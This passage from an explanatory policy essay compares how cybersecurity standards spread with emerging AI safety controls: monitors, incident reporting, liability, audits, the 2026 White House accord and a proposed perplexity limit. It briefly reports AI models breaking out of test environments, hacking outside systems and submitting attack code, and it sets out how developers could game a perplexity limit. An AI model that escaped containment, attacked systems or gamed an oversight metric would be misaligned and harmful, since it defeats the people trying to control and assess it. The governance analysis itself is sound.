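Some rules are easier to enforce on an agent than on a chatbot. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions perfectly if it sees every action and can stop each one. A company may not be able to tell from an agent's code whether the agent will ever try to make a payment, but the company's payment system can block every payment the agent attempts.

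This works only if the action itself is harmful. Programmers routinely submit code to open-source projects, and Mythos 5's submission was an attack because of what the code did. To stop it, a monitor would have had to judge the code, which is the original difficulty, or block all contact with outside projects. Cohen noted that isolated computers lose the benefits of other people's work, and a programming agent that can't download anything is likewise much less useful.

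New releases cause a different problem, because they can add dangerous abilities that updates to ordinary software normally don't. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was much better at hacking than the model before it, even with filtering. A company that approved a coding assistant in the spring might therefore need tighter limits by the autumn, although it had changed nothing itself. Limits on access stay reliable for longer than judgements about what a model can do, because an assistant with no access to the payment system can't make payments unless a new version is good enough at hacking to get in.

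### Which controls depend on the task?

The main AI controls differ in how much a developer or user needs to know about the task:

| Control | Depends on the task? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | No | A thief could use a stolen model for anything |
| Testing each release for dangerous abilities | No | The tests measure what the model can do, whoever uses it |
| Logging what the model does | Mostly no | Investigators need records after any incident, though the details vary |
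| Refusing child sexual abuse material | No | It is harmful whatever the purpose |
| Limiting tools and data | Yes | A calendar assistant and a coding agent need different access |
| Blocking particular actions | Yes | Payments are normal for some agents and not for others |
| Testing for misaligned behaviour | Partly | A model may behave well in one task and badly in another |
| Refusing requests that could help attackers or defenders | Yes | The right answer depends on the user's purpose |

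Weight protection and logging could go into a common catalog, much as security controls did, because a bank and a hospital need nearly the same thing. The catalog could also include a duty to test each release, even if developers disagree about which results are acceptable. Limits on tools and actions suit overlays, because the organisation that uses the model knows the task.

Refusals are the hardest controls to standardise, because the developer has to set the rule without knowing the user's purpose. Vetting customers can supply some of that information. For example, a developer that has confirmed a customer protects hospital networks can answer ransomware questions that it would refuse from an anonymous user. But a vetted customer can still lie about a particular request, and two developers may disagree about who counts as a defender.

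## Do the pressures that spread security controls exist for AI?

Most of these pressures exist for AI, but as of late 2026 few allow anyone to punish a developer for leaving out a particular control. The EU and California have gone furthest and can fine developers that fail to report serious incidents. Most of the other pressures depend on lawsuits that rarely reach a verdict or on audits that developers have agreed to.

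| Pressure | Who can punish whom | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The EU and California's attorney general can fine developers | Whether the developer reported a serious incident in time |
| Liability | Injured people can sue developers and the companies that use their models | Whether the product was defective or the company careless |
| Insurance | Insurers can refuse cover, charge more or exclude AI | The customer's answers, sometimes with an audit |
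| Government purchasing | Agencies can reject a supplier | Whatever the contract specifies |
| Outside audit | Auditors can publish criticism | What the developer lets them see |
| Agreements between states | Governments can criticise each other | Mostly each other's reports |

### Incidents and lawsuits

Under California's SB 53, developers of the most powerful models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

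California's definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, so a developer might not have to report a model that broke into a company's network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. The public knows about them largely because the companies chose to disclose them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a newspaper report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

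Unlike data-breach notices, the new AI reports go to officials, not to the people affected. California is due to start publishing anonymous yearly summaries in 2027. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news stories, so it misses incidents that reporters don't hear about. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Mina Narayanan, Alexandra Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that professional organisations could collect anonymous reports from people in the industry and protect whistleblowers.

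Liability has done little for software security. In the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, a webinar on US policy, the law professor Paul Rosenzweig says there is "in practice no liability at all" for software, and cites the contracts that customers click through. Such a contract wouldn't stop a lawsuit by someone who never agreed to it, such as a person who lost money to a scam that a chatbot wrote. But the victim would probably have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness, as well as the scammer's lie, caused the loss.

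Courts have barely begun to decide which safeguards AI companies should have. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so the case produced no verdict on the company's safeguards. Most data-breach lawsuits have been just as uninformative about security controls. The EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, but the revised rules apply only to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

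Legislators could offer developers a safe harbour for following an approved framework, as Ohio does for security. Choi's objection to Ohio's law would then apply more strongly, because AI frameworks let developers choose even the level of danger at which safeguards begin.

Investors may soon be able to sue as well. According to Basu, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus for a share offering. Because such warnings help protect a company against shareholders who later claim that it misled them, the threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to describe its risks, but not necessarily to reduce them.

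### Insurers and government buyers

Some insurers exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that removes generative AI harms from ordinary business liability cover. Others sell AI cover separately. A policy introduced at Lloyd's of London in 2025 pays for some losses when a company's chatbot makes mistakes. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against its own standard.

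Exclusions also slow research, since an insurer that doesn't cover AI collects no claims data on it. Insurers will probably learn most about everyday errors, such as a chatbot that promises customers the wrong refund, because these are frequent and cheap. A failure in a widely used model is harder to insure because it could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

Government purchasing helped make NIST's security framework a common standard, and *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) argues that it could do the same for AI. The US government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and suppliers often apply its requirements to their commercial business too. But AI accounted for only $3.3 billion of government contracts in 2022. In September 2026, OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the threat of losing government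 work may not worry it much.

Schoemaker, who also wrote for CSET, describes how hard it was to check suppliers' security. The Defense Department at first let suppliers vouch for their own security. In 2019, an audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. The department then planned to audit suppliers on site before awarding contracts. After suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, it cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. An outside assessment cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment, and neither figure included the cost of the controls themselves.

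Auditing the few companies that build frontier models would cost far less in total, but government buyers don't yet have an agreed test to apply. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that the Defense Department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

Other US testing schemes are voluntary or partly secret. *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (Tews, 2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In another voluntary scheme, the NSA decides which models are covered, and AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI* questions why that process is classified. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises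 a US executive order for giving some organisations the title "trusted partner" without established criteria.

### Auditors and other governments

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
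2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and hears from the auditors.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

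Some companies already give outside auditors access, but the auditors can't always publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check it.

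In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators will verify safety practices and report incidents. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants legislation on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators.

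A legal duty would not by itself determine who chooses the auditor. Manufacturers shopped around for lenient laboratories under ITSEC, and AI developers could do the same. CSET recommends studying how to designate bodies to accredit the certifiers and keep their assessments consistent.

Agreements between states are even harder to enforce. The AI treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024 doesn't provide for fines on countries that break it. CSET suggests that the US start discussions in the G7 about an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force can put a country on a public list, and foreign banks then treat that country's business with more suspicion. For AI, governments might restrict sales of advanced chips to a listed country, but they would first have to agree on which countries to list.

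### What have others learned from security?

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, calls security standards and testing "at best a partial success" in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper on Microsoft's website. He knows of no better answer, but he thinks the failures had a lot to do with politics and may show how AI standards will fail too. His verdict fits the Orange Book well but seems a little harsh on the catalogs for organisations, which spread widely even though the evidence for many of their controls is thin.

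Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US schemes that make companies follow security standards, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They found that a scheme needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. If any of these was weak, fewer companies complied. Mitch and colleagues, who work at the research institute RAND, then compared four approaches for AI:

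| Approach | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | High | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to the US government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about security against threats such as model theft, so they may not hold for alignment. The White House accord is closest to the bottom row, although its outside audits go beyond ordinary self-regulation. It has some verification but no penalties.

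The payment-card rules show that an industry scheme can work better than the table suggests. Shops complied because the card companies could stop them from taking card payments. A chip-maker such as Nvidia could in theory refuse to supply AI developers that didn't comply, but it would lose sales to its best customers.

CSET drew its lessons from workshops on standards in several industries. It recommends retesting AI systems as they change, more rigorously where the risk is higher. It also recommends that NIST support testbeds that show whether AI standards are effective. This would be an improvement, because security specialists mostly looked for such evidence after the controls were in use.

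### Start now or wait?

Specialists disagree about when to write AI standards. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), describes a session on how AI agents should prove their identity. Some participants wanted to begin a formal process to agree on requirements. Others preferred to let several designs develop at once and see what the industry settled on.

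In *What AI Policy Can Learn from Cyber*, former US deputy national cyber director Stewart Gloster argues against waiting to set AI standards. She says that delay could lock in flawed systems and that cybersecurity made progress by putting good practice into adaptable standards.

The Orange Book standardised mandatory access control too early, and the National Bureau of Standards was probably right to hold off on standardising risk analysis. But waiting can leave companies with systems that don't work together. The ITU session ended by calling for early coordination on shared requirements, partly to avoid repeating the fragmentation of human identity systems. That seems a sensible compromise. For example, an agent might have to show who authorised it and what it may do, while developers remain free to choose the technology.

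Standards bodies will struggle to keep pace if their rules depend on particular models:

| Standard | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SP 800-53 | FISMA becomes law, December 2002 | Publication, February 2005 | 2 years |
| British code as an international standard | First vote, 1996 | Publication, December 2000 | 4 years |
| Audits of US defence suppliers | Audit of nine contractors, 2019 | Requirements begin to enter contracts, November 2025 | 6 years |
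| NIST's AI overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | Planned completion, 2027 | About 2 years |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that NIST released its concept paper. Over the next 15 months, OpenAI released at least six new numbered versions, or one every two and a half months, and reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. At that rate, it would release about ten versions in the time NIST took to write the first SP 800-53.

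This matters little for a rule such as encrypting stored weights, which suits any model, but much more for a pass mark on a test. A committee that chose a pass mark with GPT-5 in mind might find that every new model failed it, or that developers had moved on to abilities the test didn't measure.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Late in 2026 two leading developers disagreed publicly about how to measure what they might limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

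Suppose the next three tokens in a text are ones to which a model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The calculation is:

loss = average of log₂(1/probability) = (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2

perplexity = 2^loss = 4

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained useful while many AI benchmarks became obsolete.

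Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised the idea of shared measures but saw three problems with this one. The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and so misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the scores Kaplan used for four OpenAI models:

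| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o and o3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o and o1 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite.

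An auditor would notice that, but subtler tricks could work. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 bits per token, and its developer trains it to treat a few dispensable words, which make up 1% of tokens, as almost impossible. If the loss on those tokens rises to 40 bits and the loss on the rest stays at 2, the average rises to 2.38 and the perplexity rises from 4 to 5.2. The model looks noticeably weaker but can still do nearly everything it could before.

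The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Even an honest comparison between companies is difficult. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. Larsen and colleagues don't think comparison is a serious obstacle, because a third party could prepare a shared set of texts. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the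 difference in this example.

The two companies agree on more than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters but are harder to interpret. When METR assessed the research speedup at Anthropic, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what much of the evidence meant.

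Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit despite its flaws if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki hadn't proposed one. Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers could keep discovering better training methods during the limit, then use them all at once when it ended.

### What could speed agreement up or slow it down?

The perplexity dispute shows how quickly a small industry can respond. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures 12 days after Pachocki published OpenAI's. In security, NIST's catalog has to suit thousands of organisations, while the main US AI developers are few enough for their chiefs to meet in one room at the White House. Worldwide agreement would need more than these companies, since Chinese developers such as Moonshot didn't sign the accord.

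The AI field can also build on existing institutions. NIST runs public reviews and has a centre that tests models, and the UK has its own institute. Neither the US nor the British government had anything like this for computer security when the Ware Report came out.

AI can also do some of the testing. For example, UK AISI runs an automated search for jailbreaks, and Anthropic uses its Mythos model to find software flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Tews, Anthropic changed the programme's rules in May 2026 to let partners share what they learn about AI threats. But faster testing won't resolve disagreements about acceptable risk, and an AI tester may miss the same problems as the model it is testing.

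Secrecy works against these pressures. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures took some consideration because they showed competitors where the company stood. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Both companies may be sincere about safety and still have good commercial reasons to withhold evidence others need to judge a control. Security companies had secrets too, but a firm could share its rules for backups without helping a rival build a better product, whereas an AI developer that explains how it measures dangerous abilities may also reveal how it creates them.

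Security specialists agreed on much of their list of controls without public data on actual harm, so the shortage of such data may be less of an obstacle to a common list for AI. It is a bigger obstacle to common thresholds. If OpenAI wants to stop at one level of risk and Anthropic at another, neither can yet use past incidents to show how much harm its choice would prevent.
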